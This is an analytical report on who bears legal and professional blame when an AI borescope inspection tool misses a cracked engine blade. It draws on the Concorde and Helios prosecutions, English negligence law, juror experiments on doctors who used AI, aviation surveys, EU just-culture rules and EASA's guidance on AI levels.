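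Prosecutors in the Concorde crash case charged Continental Airlines, its welder John Taylor, his supervisor Stanley Ford, two former senior staff of Concorde's manufacturer and a former head of the French aviation authority with manslaughter, which carried up to five years in prison. In December 2010 a court in Pontoise convicted only Continental and Taylor. It fined the airline €200,000 and gave Taylor a suspended sentence of 15 months. It acquitted Ford, as The Engineer's *Continental Airlines to appeal Concorde crash judgement* reported.

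The court also found that the manufacturer's staff had supervised the Concorde programme negligently for years, but it treated this as a civil matter. It ordered EADS, which had taken over the manufacturer, to pay 30% of the damages and Continental to pay 70%. According to City A.M.'s *Continental found guilty at Concorde crash trial in France*, insurers could then seek reimbursement from both companies for what they had already paid to families.

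In November 2012 an appeal court in Versailles overturned the convictions of Taylor and Continental. It held that Taylor had ignored industry norms (Insurance Journal, 2012) but ruled that neither he nor Continental could have predicted the result. The judge said that even if Taylor knew the strip might come off, he "could never have imagined" that it would cause such a disaster (TheJournal.ie). Although the mistake was not a crime, Continental still had to pay Air France €1 million in civil damages (DW, *Concorde verdict overturned*, 2012).

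Insurance did not protect Taylor from prosecution. Air France, Continental and others had compensated most of the families years earlier, and the trial's main purpose was to assign responsibility, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Continental Concord crash conviction overturned by French court*. Taylor said after his conviction that the case had "destroyed my life", and he waited almost two more years for his acquittal.

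His successful defence would not work well for the engineer in the missed-crack case. Hardly anyone would expect a loose strip to bring down another airline's aircraft, but a borescope inspection is meant to prevent a cracked blade from breaking in flight. The engineer would have to argue instead that they could not reasonably have known about the crack.

### The engineer in the Helios case

On 14 August 2005 a Boeing 737 of the Cypriot airline Helios Airways crashed near Athens, killing all 121 people on board. Its pressurisation control was set to manual, and the crew didn't notice this in their pre-flight checks, FlightGlobal reports. They misunderstood the warning as the aircraft climbed, and then lost consciousness from lack of oxygen. Greek prosecutors said that the engineer Alan Irwin had left the switch in manual after maintenance. His defence denied this and argued that the crew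 had a duty to set the aircraft up for flight.

In 2012 an Athens court convicted Irwin and the airline's managing director, operations manager and chief pilot of manslaughter by negligence, and sentenced each to ten years. According to Greek Reporter, the court found the other three guilty of letting the aircraft fly with an unfit crew. All four remained free on bail while they appealed.

In February 2013, an appeal court acquitted Irwin, the engineer who had worked on the aircraft, but convicted the other three, who were managers at the airline. They each paid about €73,000 instead of going to prison, according to Cyprus Mail's *Sixteenth anniversary of Helios air disaster* (2021).

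Irwin was acquitted because the appeal judges decided that the flight crew should have noticed the switch, so they could not blame him for the accident, according to *Helios. This could happen to any one of us* (2013), published in Techlog, an engineers' union magazine that firmly supported him. Techlog also puts the defence team's costs at more than €3 million. The airline's insurer paid only after the team threatened to sue it. An engineer who expects an employer to fund a criminal defence would be safer with that promise in writing.

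Techlog writes that the Cypriot authorities charged Irwin and later dropped the case, but FlightGlobal reports that they never indicted him. A Cypriot court had earlier acquitted the airline's executives, so courts in two countries reached opposite verdicts over the same accident.

If Techlog reports the judges' reason correctly, a person who makes a mistake may escape liability when someone else should have caught it later. In the missed-crack case, the inspector could try arguing that the certifying engineer should have caught the crack. The certifying engineer can't say the same of anyone later, because pilots can't look for cracked turbine blades during pre-flight checks.

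### A company's own fault

Courts can also look beyond the people nearest the accident. In May 2026 the Paris appeal court found both Airbus and Air France at fault over the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people (Cour d'appel, 2026). The court rejected Airbus's argument that only the pilots' errors caused the crash, and held that Air France had been negligent because its training didn't prepare the crew for the situation they faced.

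Lawyers could make a similar argument against a maintenance organisation that introduced an AI tool without teaching its engineers what the tool tends to miss. But none of these three cases involved an AI inspection tool, and the judgment on Flight 447 concerned companies. A finding against the employer might help an engineer on trial but would not automatically clear them.

### What a competent engineer would have done

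To win a negligence claim in England, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable loss. Under the Bolam test, named after a 1957 medical case, courts judge a professional by what a reasonable body of the same profession would have done. In a later case, Bolitho, the court added that the profession's opinion must be logically defensible. Bolam still applies when clinicians use AI, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026).

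Few AI liability cases of any kind had reached the courts when the law firm Burges Salmon wrote *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* about the UKJT's statement. The analysis below therefore applies general principles of English law to the missed-crack case, drawing on medicine, and doesn't rest on a judgment about AI-assisted inspection.

The engineer's lawyers would call other certifying engineers to testify that they would also have accepted the tool's clear result under the approved procedure. That could be a strong defence, but a court could still reject a common practice if it made no sense, such as letting a tool clear every blade when nobody had asked how many cracks it missed.

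The UKJT thinks that professionals are likely to be negligent if they don't investigate an AI system before using it or don't oversee its output. They should also understand the system well enough for the work. In maintenance, the organisation chooses and tests the tool, while the engineer can do little more than oversee its results. An engineer who only confirms that the inspector copied the result onto the work card would have trouble showing that they oversaw the system's output.

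Some lawyers expect the user to bear most of the liability. *AI in aviation*, an article by the American law firm MBHB, suggests that a court could hold users individually liable because a reasonable user knows that AI is unpredictable. That reasoning is weak if the employer imposed the tool and never told the engineer how often it misses defects. *Accidental injustice* argues that in English medicine, clinicians would probably be the only people found negligent when defective software harms a patient. The UKJT, however, suggests that the developer of a tool for reading scans may owe a duty of care if it should have known that errors were likely, harmful and difficult for radiologists to detect. Cracks missed by an inspection tool could meet those conditions.

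### Whether a check would have found the crack

A careless engineer is not liable in negligence if a careful check would also have missed the crack. The claimant must usually show that the harm probably would not have happened if the engineer had been careful.

An experiment could help to settle this. The UKJT mentions simulations as a way to fill gaps in the evidence. In the missed-crack case, an expert could mix the saved video with videos of sound blades and show them to 20 engineers who know nothing about the accident. If 17 find the crack, the claimant has a good argument. If only four do, the claim against the engineer probably fails, although the inspector might still have to explain why the video was so poor. Experts who already know which blade broke would be much less useful, because they would know where to look.

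A defendant could argue that checking would probably have made no difference, because people have a poor record at catching a tool's mistakes, and could cite the nuclear trainees, who caught fewer than half of the program's misses. The claimant could answer that the right comparison is a careful search of every blade, not the quick look that people usually give after a tool has found nothing.

Mandagere explains that a court may treat the claimant's evidence more generously if someone didn't keep the video, or note why they trusted the result, when they should have. In some injury cases where science couldn't establish the cause, English courts have also accepted that it was enough for the defendant to have materially increased the risk. The UKJT thinks they might extend this to opaque AI systems. A maintenance organisation that deletes its videos after a week therefore takes a legal risk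 as well as losing evidence.

### Following the tool or rejecting it

The arguments change with what the engineer did and whether the tool was right.

| | Tool was right | Tool was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer followed it | The tool cleared a sound blade, which later broke for another reason. Claimant: the engineer never checked the result. Defence: a check would have found nothing. | The tool cleared a cracked blade. Claimant: no competent engineer would release an engine on an unchecked result. Defence: competent engineers do so under the approved procedure, and the crack was too faint to see. |
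| Engineer rejected it | The tool marked a crack, but the engineer dismissed it as soot. Claimant: the engineer ignored a warning. Defence: the engineer examined the blade, recorded a reason, and other engineers would have agreed. | The tool cleared a cracked blade, but the engineer found the crack and stopped the release. Claimant: the airline wants the cost of the delay. Defence: the crack was real and outside limits. |

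The missed-crack case belongs in the top right cell. An engineer in the bottom left cell looks worse because there is a written warning about the blade that broke, but dismissing a warning can be reasonable. In the invented figures from earlier, the tool raised about 21 false alarms for every real crack it marked, so an engineer who never dismissed a warning would keep taking sound engines out of service. The defence would have to get the court to consider those false alarms as well as the warning that proved correct.

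Following the tool only partly protects an engineer from being sued. Agreeing with the tool is no defence if the procedure required the engineer to look at the video and they didn't. Following a false alarm is unlikely to hurt anyone, but the airline may claim the cost of an unnecessary engine removal.

### Whether it could be negligent not to use the tool

Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don't* observes that doctors could face criticism for following wrong advice from an AI system or for leaving a useful one switched off. The UKJT accepts that failing to use AI can be negligent. Its medical example is a radiologist who doesn't use an effective system that could have detected a cancer. The test is whether "a reasonable professional of a comparable rank/specialism" would have used AI in that situation, as quoted in Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing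 to use AI*. A&O Shearman reads the radiology example as suggesting that liability is likely only if the choice of tool could make a major difference to the outcome.

A certifying engineer has less freedom to choose tools than a radiologist might. They can't use their own software to inspect an engine, because the work must follow the maintenance data and the organisation's approved procedures. If those procedures require an AI tool and the engineer doesn't use it, the claimant can rely on that breach of procedure. If the organisation never bought a tool, the claim should be brought against the organisation.

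That claim would be difficult at present. Real figures like the invented ones used earlier, in which the tool more than halved the number of missed cracks, would help a claimant. Without published miss rates, it would be hard to prove that a particular tool would have found a particular crack. It is also unclear whether competent workshops generally use such a tool. The claim would become much easier if an engine manufacturer's manual required the tool, or if independent tests showed that it reliably found cracks that people missed.

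## Fear of blame and how it changes decisions

An engineer who knows about the Concorde and Helios prosecutions may start choosing whatever is easiest to defend afterwards. Suppose the tool marks a spot on a blade, but the engineer looks at it and thinks it is soot. Removing the engine would annoy the airline, but dismissing the mark would leave a written warning in the file that investigators would read if the blade broke. So the engineer may deliberately follow the tool while believing it is wrong, which makes this different from automation bias.

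Nobody seems to have measured how often certifying engineers make this choice. The evidence comes from surveys of aviation workers, research on why technicians don't report problems, and experiments in which members of the public judged doctors who had used AI.

### What aviation workers told EASA

Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, reports an EASA survey of 231 aviation professionals that closed in January 2024. Respondents read eight invented scenarios and rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7. Most were senior, and all had some link to AI in their work. About 80% worked in technical areas of the industry and 17% for national authorities. Berlenga's profile of the respondents doesn't show how many worked in maintenance, so even the answers about maintenance may come largely from people who have never signed a release.

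The maintenance scenario is close to the missed-crack case. A drone scans an aircraft made of a new material that the usual inspection methods can't assess. An AI system then gives each structure a green, amber or red light, where amber means that a person must check it. The respondent must then sign off the aircraft's airworthiness.

Of the 199 people who answered the question about acceptance, 49% would accept relying on the AI's assessment, 35% would not, and the rest had no opinion. Average trust was 4.19, just above the middle of the scale.

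EASA asked the 70 people who would not accept it to explain why, and sorted their answers into 283 points. Of these, 47 (about one in six) were about the difficulty of dividing responsibility, the problem of managing accountability, or the view that the signer isn't responsible for the AI's check. The most common single reason was the need for human oversight, with 35 points.

One respondent imagined an accident caused by fatigue that the system had missed, and asked, "my signature is still there so would I be charged with neglect?" Another would certify that the automated check had taken place, "but not the quality of the result". A third expected the system's producer to be responsible too if the engineer had to sign.

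The survey's figures on who should be responsible come from a different scenario, set in air traffic control. An AI controller directs aircraft through a sector while a human colleague, the planner, coordinates traffic into and out of it. The AI fails and two aircraft come too close, but no harm results. Each respondent chose one party to hold responsible and one to hold accountable.

| Party | Responsible | Accountable |
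| --- | --- | --- |
| Air traffic service provider | 34.2% | 39.0% |
| Designer of the AI controller | 22.9% | 13.0% |
| Approval or oversight authority | 15.6% | 27.3% |
| Manufacturer of the AI controller | 14.7% | 15.2% |
| Human planner | 12.6% | 5.6% |

Few respondents wanted to blame the human, and 98% wanted rules on accountability for highly automated systems. But the results would probably differ for a certifying engineer. Respondents knew from the scenario that the AI had failed. The planner had a separate job and never vouched for the AI's work, whereas the engineer in the missed-crack case signed for an inspection that included the tool's result.

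Respondents may also expect something different from what they think is fair. When asked about working alongside the AI controller, one wrote, "I would fear that any mistakes made by the automation would be made mine".

### Little evidence from the hangar

Miller, Holley and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in AI in Commercial Aviation Maintenance*, surveyed 102 people who worked in maintenance. About one-third were technicians, one-third were managers, and the rest had other roles. Only 37% said they trusted AI to assist with maintenance tasks, 21% did not, and the others were neutral.

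Almost 64% of respondents said it was extremely important to be able to override the AI's decisions and stay informed and engaged, and another 25% said it was very important. About 29% would trust an AI agent to decide without them, while 36% would not. Miller and colleagues conclude that 70% don't trust AI to decide, but that figure includes everyone who gave a neutral answer.

None of the reported questions is about blame or signing. The answers show that maintenance staff want the power to overrule the tool, but not whether they would dare to overrule it with an aircraft waiting and a warning on file.

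Interviews with certifying engineers about signing for AI results would help most, but there seem to be hardly any in the published research. *A Work-Centered Approach for Cyber-Physical-Social System Design* (2021) draws on fieldwork at a Canadian engine workshop. To help design better systems, it compares the written procedures with the ways inspectors compensate for the limits of their manuals and tools. This is useful background on how inspectors work, but it doesn't cover what they fear when they sign.

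### Why technicians keep quiet

There is better evidence that fear affects whether people in maintenance speak up. For *Technicians' attitudes to report unsafe practices in aircraft maintenance*, Lam and Chan interviewed 62 working aircraft technicians. Many had known about unsafe practices and chosen not to report them, mainly because the workplace culture and management style made them afraid of a reprimand. They also mentioned team pressure, damage to relationships and retaliation.

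Many of these technicians had never experienced retaliation themselves, yet fear of it dominated their attitude to work. Technicians may therefore be afraid even at a company that has never punished anyone for a report.

The interviews were about unsafe practices in general and did not involve AI, but the same silence could hide an inspection tool's weaknesses. If technicians in a hangar know that nobody watches the borescope videos any more and none of them reports it, the accountable manager may go on believing that the engineers check the tool's results.

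Maintenance staff face obstacles to reporting errors besides fear. *Reporting Error in Aircraft Maintenance* (Twyman, 2015), a master's thesis from New Zealand, surveyed them online about their reporting systems. The answers pointed to a lack of company support, poor training and too little feedback. The thesis also found that engineers believed they would report an error but were not good enough at recognising one. This would be a serious problem with an AI tool, because an engineer who accepts a result showing no defects usually has no sign that anything has gone wrong.

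Research on blame also suggests that punishing errors can lead to more punishment. The psychologist James Reason described a "blame cycle", discussed by Twyman, in which managers treat an error as a free choice and so respond with warnings and sanctions. These do little to prevent unintended errors, and the next person to make the same error looks more blameworthy because they seem to have ignored a warning.

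A maintenance organisation could easily start such a cycle with a memo telling engineers to always verify the tool's output. If they still have ten minutes for each verification, the memo will hardly change how many cracks they find, but it will make the next engineer who misses one look disobedient.

### How jurors judge a doctor who used AI

Whether an engineer is right to fear a recorded warning depends partly on how other people judge someone who ignored one. The experiments on this come from medicine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one, which had 1,334 American adults as participants according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. Participants read about two radiologists being sued, one for missing a brain bleed and the other for missing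 an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. The results for the brain bleed were as follows.

| What participants learned | Share siding with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants saw its false omission rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

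The radiologist missed the bleed each time, but about 1.5 times as many participants sided with the patient when the AI had found it as when the AI had missed it too.

The false omission rate is the share of AI-cleared scans that contain the abnormality. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suggests that people often assume AI gets everything right, and become more sympathetic to the radiologist when they learn that it doesn't. The experiment also tested the false discovery rate, the share of the AI's alerts that are wrong. In the report's invented example, that rate would be about 95.5%. An engineer who had dismissed a real warning would want a court to hear that figure.

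The same research team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affected how people judged the radiologist. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the 2026 experiment, in which 282 people read about the brain bleed. In both versions, the AI had flagged the scan. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice.

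So a first reading without the tool's answer might help people find more defects, and it could also make those people easier to defend. But according to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a double reading reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality, as in the missed-crack case.

### Same treatment, different blame

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an earlier experiment on treatment decisions, which analysed answers from 1,356 of the 2,000 American adults recruited. Each participant read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer with advice from an AI system, which recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient always came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, so a higher score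 means less blame.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts usually rely on a court-appointed expert, while American juries weigh testimony from experts hired by each side.

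| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, which must be a misprint on a seven-point scale.

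The first two rows are the most useful for an engineer. The doctor gave the same ordinary dose in both cases, but American participants in 2020 rated the decision 1.22 points lower when it went against the AI's advice. By 2023, the difference had shrunk to 0.42 points. Among the German doctors it was 0.24 points, which was not statistically significant.

Tacconelli and colleagues stress that the overall pattern held up: doctors who accepted standard advice got the best ratings. That is true of the lay participants, but the penalty for rejecting the AI was much smaller in the later American sample. The public may have become less impressed by AI, or the two samples may have differed. It would be risky to treat the 2020 figures as a fixed fact about jurors.

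### What carries over to aviation

These experiments are a poor guide to what would happen to a certifying engineer. Injured passengers normally claim from the airline, so an engineer is less likely than an American doctor to face a jury over compensation. An aviation authority considering whether to suspend a licence employs people who know the trade, and they may judge more like the German doctors, who were generally more lenient than the lay participants.

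The experiments also left out much of what happens in a real case. Participants in the cancer study did not hear experts argue, and they were told that the doctor's decision had caused the harm. In the missed-crack case, causation would be one of the main disputes. A doctor may also have discretion over a dose, but the engineer must apply the manual's limits.

Still, the blame an engineer expects affects their decision, even if a court would treat them more leniently. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers on the radiology studies, describes the worry in the Penn State article: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you". An engineer could have the same worry without having read the research.

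### When it pays to follow the tool

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how this expectation could change decisions. Suppose the engineer thinks only about their own costs. Let *r* be the personal cost of removing an engine needlessly, such as a complaint from the airline and an awkward talk with the manager. Let *b* be the personal cost of leaving a real defect in the engine and getting the blame. If the chance that the defect is real is *p*, the engineer can expect these costs:

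- Removing the engine costs (1 − *p*) × *r*, because the removal is needless only if there is no defect.
- Leaving it on the wing costs *p* × *b*, because the blame follows only if there is one.

Removal is the cheaper choice for the engineer when *p* is greater than *r* / (*r* + *b*).

Suppose that without an AI tool, being blamed for a miss would be nine times as bad for the engineer as a needless removal. The engineer then removes the engine only if the chance of a real defect is above 10%. Now suppose that the tool has recorded a flag on the blade, and that ignoring a written warning makes the blame 11 times worse. A miss is now 99 times as bad for the engineer as a needless removal, and the threshold falls to 1%.

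In the earlier example, about 4.5% of the tool's flags were on cracked blades. With no other information about a flag, the engineer would dismiss it at the old threshold but always obey it at the new one. The chance of a crack is the same in both cases, but the record has made dismissing the flag riskier for the engineer personally.

With those invented rates, the tool would raise at least one false alarm in about 80% of inspections of an 80-blade stage. If engineers acted on every flag, most inspections would end with a needless removal, which would be very expensive.

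In practice, the engineer would look at the marked spot first, and how much that helps depends on how well they can examine it. Out of 100,000 blades, the tool flagged 95 with cracks and 1,998 without. A hurried engineer might mistake 40% of the flagged cracks for soot and correctly dismiss 80% of the false alarms. Of the flagged blades this engineer believes are sound, 38 would have cracks and about 1,598 would not, so the chance of a crack would still be 2.3%. The engineer would release the engine at the 10% threshold but remove it at the 1% threshold, despite believing the mark is soot.

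If the engineer has time for a better look, and mistakes only 10% of the cracks for soot while recognising 98% of the false alarms, the chance that a flag judged to be soot is really a crack falls to about 0.5%. Even an engineer who cares only about self-protection can then dismiss the flag. So more time and clearer pictures could prevent some defensive removals without any change in how much engineers fear blame.

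Telling investigators about the tool's false alarms might also help. If the loss from a blamed miss then fell from 99 times *r* to 19 times *r*, the threshold would rise to 5%, just above the 4.5% chance that a flag is real. The radiology experiment makes this effect plausible but can't provide a figure for aviation.

### Caution in the wrong place

Some defensive removals may be good for passengers. What an engineer personally stands to lose doesn't include the harm to everyone else, and a broken blade can do far more harm than a needless removal. If the harm to the public from leaving a cracked blade in the engine were 199 times the cost of a needless removal, the right threshold for the public would be 0.5%. An engineer with a personal threshold of 10% would be far too relaxed, and one with a threshold of 1% would be closer to what the public needs. An engineer who follows the tool out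 of fear is therefore not necessarily making aviation less safe.

But this caution applies mostly to blades that the tool has flagged. In the missed-crack case the tool had flagged nothing, so the engineer had no written warning to worry about, and the personal harm from a blamed miss was still only nine times *r*, the harm from a needless removal. With the invented rates, the tool passes a cracked blade about once in 250 inspections, and a full search would find 90% of those cracks. Searching the whole stage would therefore spare the engineer, on average, harm equal to about 3% of *r*. If spending an hour on the video and delaying the aircraft would be worse for the engineer than that, a self-protective engineer would not search.

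Fear of blame could even make inspections worse by discouraging engineers from checking the video themselves. An engineer who searches it and finds a faint mark that the tool has passed must either record it or keep quiet. Recording it creates a warning that could later count against them if they release the engine. Not looking avoids this choice, but an investigator may later ask why nobody looked.

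An organisation worried about defensive removals might also ask the producer to raise the score threshold, but this would hide more real cracks as well as false alarms.

### What just culture protects

Aviation partly addresses these fears through just culture, the principle that people should not be punished for honest mistakes. Regulation (EU) No 376/2014, the European law on reporting safety occurrences, gives the principle legal force. The regulation's definition protects actions, omissions and decisions in keeping with a person's experience and training, but not gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

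The person who signs a release to service is among those who must report certain occurrences, normally within 72 hours of learning of them. In return, the regulation offers these protections:

- An employer may not treat staff badly because of information in a report, whether they wrote the report or it mentions them.
- In disciplinary or administrative proceedings under national law, nobody may use a report against the person who made it or the people it mentions.
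- Member states should not bring proceedings over an unpremeditated or inadvertent breach that they know about only because someone reported it, though this is subject to national criminal law.
- Each organisation must consult its staff representatives and adopt internal rules on just culture, and staff can complain to a national body if someone breaks the regulation's protections.

These protections do not cover wilful misconduct. They also do not cover a manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure to take the care that the situation plainly required.

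Suppose the missed crack had been found at the next inspection rather than in flight. The engineer could report that the tool had passed the blade, and the regulation would bar the employer from punishing anyone on the basis of that report. An organisation would learn from such reports how often its tool fails. But the regulation can't remove the fear that Lam and Chan found among technicians who had never experienced retaliation.

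The protection is much weaker after an accident. If a blade breaks in flight, the authorities will learn of the missed crack from the engine, so the rule about breaches known only through a report may not help. The regulation also does not prevent a prosecutor from bringing a criminal case, and it would not have stopped the Concorde and Helios prosecutions, which both followed crashes. An engineer's report may even alert people to a problem that a prosecutor later investigates using other evidence.

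### Whether it covers reliance on a tool

The regulation doesn't mention AI, and its definition of just culture doesn't depend on the equipment a person used. If an engineer was properly trained on the tool and accepted a clear result under an approved procedure, their decision was in keeping with their training. That looks like the honest conduct that just culture should protect, even though the tool was wrong.

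An engineer is in a much worse position if they knew the manual required a person to view every blade and signed even though nobody had. An employer could call that a wilful violation, and the tool's good reputation would be a weak excuse.

The hard cases lie between these. For example, the procedure might have told the engineer to "review the tool's output", and everyone in the hangar took this to mean reading one line on the work card. The employer could say that the engineer ignored an obvious risk. The engineer could reply that nobody had explained the risk, and that managers had known about the habit for months. The definition's reference to experience and training seems to favour the engineer, since an organisation can hardly expect someone to recognise weaknesses that it never taught them about. But the employer, and perhaps later a court, would have to decide whether the neglect was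 gross.

Some respondents to EASA's survey wanted more clarity on this. One asked for a "tailored just culture for AI", and another suggested workshops on accountability and just culture. An organisation could start by stating in its own rules that an engineer who examines a flagged blade, records a reason and dismisses the flag will not be disciplined merely because the flag turns out to be right. This would lower the engineer's personal risk in disagreeing with the tool, but only the part the employer controls, because the rule would not bind a prosecutor.

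## How regulators divide duties between the tool and its user

An employer's promise not to discipline an engineer who overrules the tool doesn't settle how much of the tool's work the engineer was supposed to check. Regulators could settle this by requiring proof that the tool works, a full check by a person, or a mixture of the two. European regulators have published guidance and a first set of proposed rules, but the maintenance rules now in force treat an AI tool much like any other test equipment.

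### EASA's levels of AI

Issue 2 of the Concept Paper (EASA, March 2024) gives non-binding guidance to companies that want to use machine learning in aviation. It sorts AI systems into levels by what they do and how much authority the user keeps, where authority means the ability to make a decision without anyone else's approval.

| Level | What the AI does | User's authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
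| 1A | Gathers, organises or analyses information | Full |
| 1B | Supports the user's choice between options | Full |
| 2A | Decides or acts, while the user can check and override every step | Full |
| 2B | Shares tasks and some decisions with the user | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, while the user steps in after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None |

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0 for AI that analyses information without interacting directly with a user or contributing to a decision.

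EASA considers accountability "unaffected compared to current practices" at Levels 1 and 2, so the certifying engineer would still answer for the release. Only Level 3, where the system has authority of its own, would require reconsidering who is accountable.

That assumption works well when authority and control go together, but in an inspection they can separate much earlier. The engineer in the missed-crack case had full authority to refuse the release but had seen nothing that gave them a reason to.

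Aviation experts disagree about whether responsibility should stay with the user as AI becomes more capable. Hayes and Skogstad (2025), in *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, interviewed ten specialists in aviation safety or AI, who averaged 22 years in aviation. Some thought of AI as an engineering component, so they would hold its designer responsible. One of them warned that thinking of AI as a person, like a pilot, makes it unclear who is responsible in an extreme case. Others wanted the pilot or controller to stay in charge, even in a more supervisory role.

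Ten people are too few to represent the industry, and they discussed responsibility in terms of pilots and controllers. Still, the component view fits an inspection tool fairly well. If a gauge leaves the factory with the wrong scale, few people would blame the mechanic who had it calibrated as required and then relied on its readings.

### Where the four tool designs fall

EASA's Concept Paper doesn't classify borescope tools, but its definitions suggest the following levels:

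- A tool that guides image capture helps to gather information, so it is Level 1A.
- A tool that draws boxes around suspected defects analyses information, which is also Level 1A. It moves to 1B if it helps the inspector choose between accepting and repairing the blade.
- A tool that ranks images is Level 1A too, because EASA includes the "organisation of incoming information according to some criteria".
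- A tool that clears blades automatically is making decisions. It is Level 2A if a person can check and override every clearance, and close to 3B if nobody looks.

The levels depend mainly on who makes the decision, and much less on what the tool has done to the evidence beforehand. A tool that ranks pictures for an inspector therefore gets a low level, even though an inspector with an aircraft waiting may never reach the picture of a cracked blade if the tool ranked it low.

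A company that is unsure of the level should choose the higher one, and it should classify the system by its most advanced capability. The level then stays fixed, even if daily use changes. So the producer in the missed-crack case could have designed the tool to support an inspector who watches the whole video, and labelled it 1B in good faith. When hangar staff stopped watching the video, the tool became an automatic clearance system, but its label stayed the same.

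One of Hayes and Skogstad's interviewees described something similar in cockpits. Pilots aren't supposed to use certain uncertified systems as their main source of information, but they do so anyway because those systems are more attractive than the certified ones. A level that describes only the intended use would not cover this.

### EASA's two maintenance examples

Issue 2 analyses two uses of AI in maintenance. The one closer to the missed-crack case is a portable device that analyses infrared images of an aircraft's structure. The technician heats the part, and water or separated layers inside it show up because they hold and conduct heat differently. The software marks suspicious areas and reports the type and severity of the damage. It could also display how much damage the manual allows at that spot, which an inspector now has to look up.

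EASA puts this device at Level 1B. The inspector decides whether the structure is sound, has only allowable damage, or needs a closer inspection or repair, and then signs for the inspection. EASA expects the software to make inspections more consistent, since much maintenance happens at night and people's attention varies over the day.

EASA also recognises that inspectors may check less thoroughly once they trust the software, and that this matters because many inspections are meant to find damage before it reaches a critical size. It responds that the human still makes the final decision, and that organisations already have safety management systems for human-factors risks.

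This answer seems too weak, because the nuclear trainees also made the final decision and still accepted more than half of the program's misses. A safety management system could deal with that problem only if someone in the organisation measured it.

The other example is a model that predicts corrosion. Planners now schedule corrosion inspections at fixed intervals for a whole fleet. A model could estimate the risk in each area of each aircraft from where it has flown, the weather, the de-icing fluid and the cargo (EASA suggests seafood may matter). Planners could then bring some inspections forward and postpone others. EASA classifies this as Level 1A because the engineer only receives information. It also describes a possible upgrade to Level 3A that would schedule inspections automatically.

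An error by the corrosion model would affect planning, before any inspection began. If the model wrongly rated a corroded area as low-risk, the planner might not order an inspection there for months. The certifying engineer could meanwhile sign an accurate release, because the release covers only the work ordered.

### What the tool has to tell its user

Most of Issue 2 is a list of objectives for the "applicant", the company that asks for approval. Several would have helped in the missed-crack case:

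- The applicant identifies the users, their responsibilities and the training that the design assumes, and documents how it took their views into account.
- The system indicates how confident it is in its output.
- The system monitors whether its inputs are within the conditions for which its performance is guaranteed.
- Explanations arrive in time to be useful, let the user judge whether the output is appropriate, and offer more detail on request.
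- The user's training covers what to do when the system reports low confidence or unsuitable inputs.
- The system records enough data for someone to explain its behaviour afterwards.

Input monitoring is probably the most valuable of these for borescope work. If soot or a bad camera angle had hidden the root of blade 43, the tool could have reported that it had no usable view, and the inspector could have taken another picture. The same warning would help a maintenance organisation that changed its camera position without realising that the network had never been trained on such views.

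The tool can explain an alert by showing the suspicious spot, but a result of "no blade outside limits" is harder to explain because there is no spot to show. A useful explanation might list the views examined for each blade, the frames discarded, and the highest-scoring suspicious spot that fell below the threshold. An engineer could read this list in a few minutes and pick out the blades that need a closer look.

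In maintenance, it is unclear who would apply for approval. An aircraft manufacturer seeks approval for its own design and can supply the evidence. The producer of an inspection tool usually doesn't need approval to sell the software to a maintenance organisation, so that organisation may be the only party that has to convince an authority. It can train its engineers, but it can't redesign the software or examine training images it has never seen.

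EASA notes that some fields, including maintenance, have no established guidance for assessing a system's safety before it enters use. It intends to develop an AI-specific method for these fields through its rulemaking. Until then, it says only that new maintenance equipment should be qualified and calibrated.

### The first proposal and the missing second one

EASA's rulemaking on AI has two steps. The first produced Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft that EASA published for public comment on 10 November 2025. It proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI across aviation.

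AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics as the consultation's main subjects. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposed requirements don't depend on a particular technology, and cover transparency, human oversight and safety throughout the system's life. The task that produced the draft builds on Issue 2, according to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*.

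Most of the burden falls on developers. Under EASA's framework, they need evidence that the data are representative, that the system works reliably within its declared limits, and that a person can understand its output. EASA also says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The user should have a workable role, with training, clear responsibility and a way to override the system.

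The second step matters more for a maintenance organisation because it could change Part-145 and specify what the organisation must do before it uses a tool to analyse its videos. AIN reported that EASA planned another proposal for 2026, which would apply the general framework to the regulations of each branch of aviation. EASA's conference paper of September 2026 lists its recent work on AI without mentioning a second proposal, so the proposal had probably not appeared by then.

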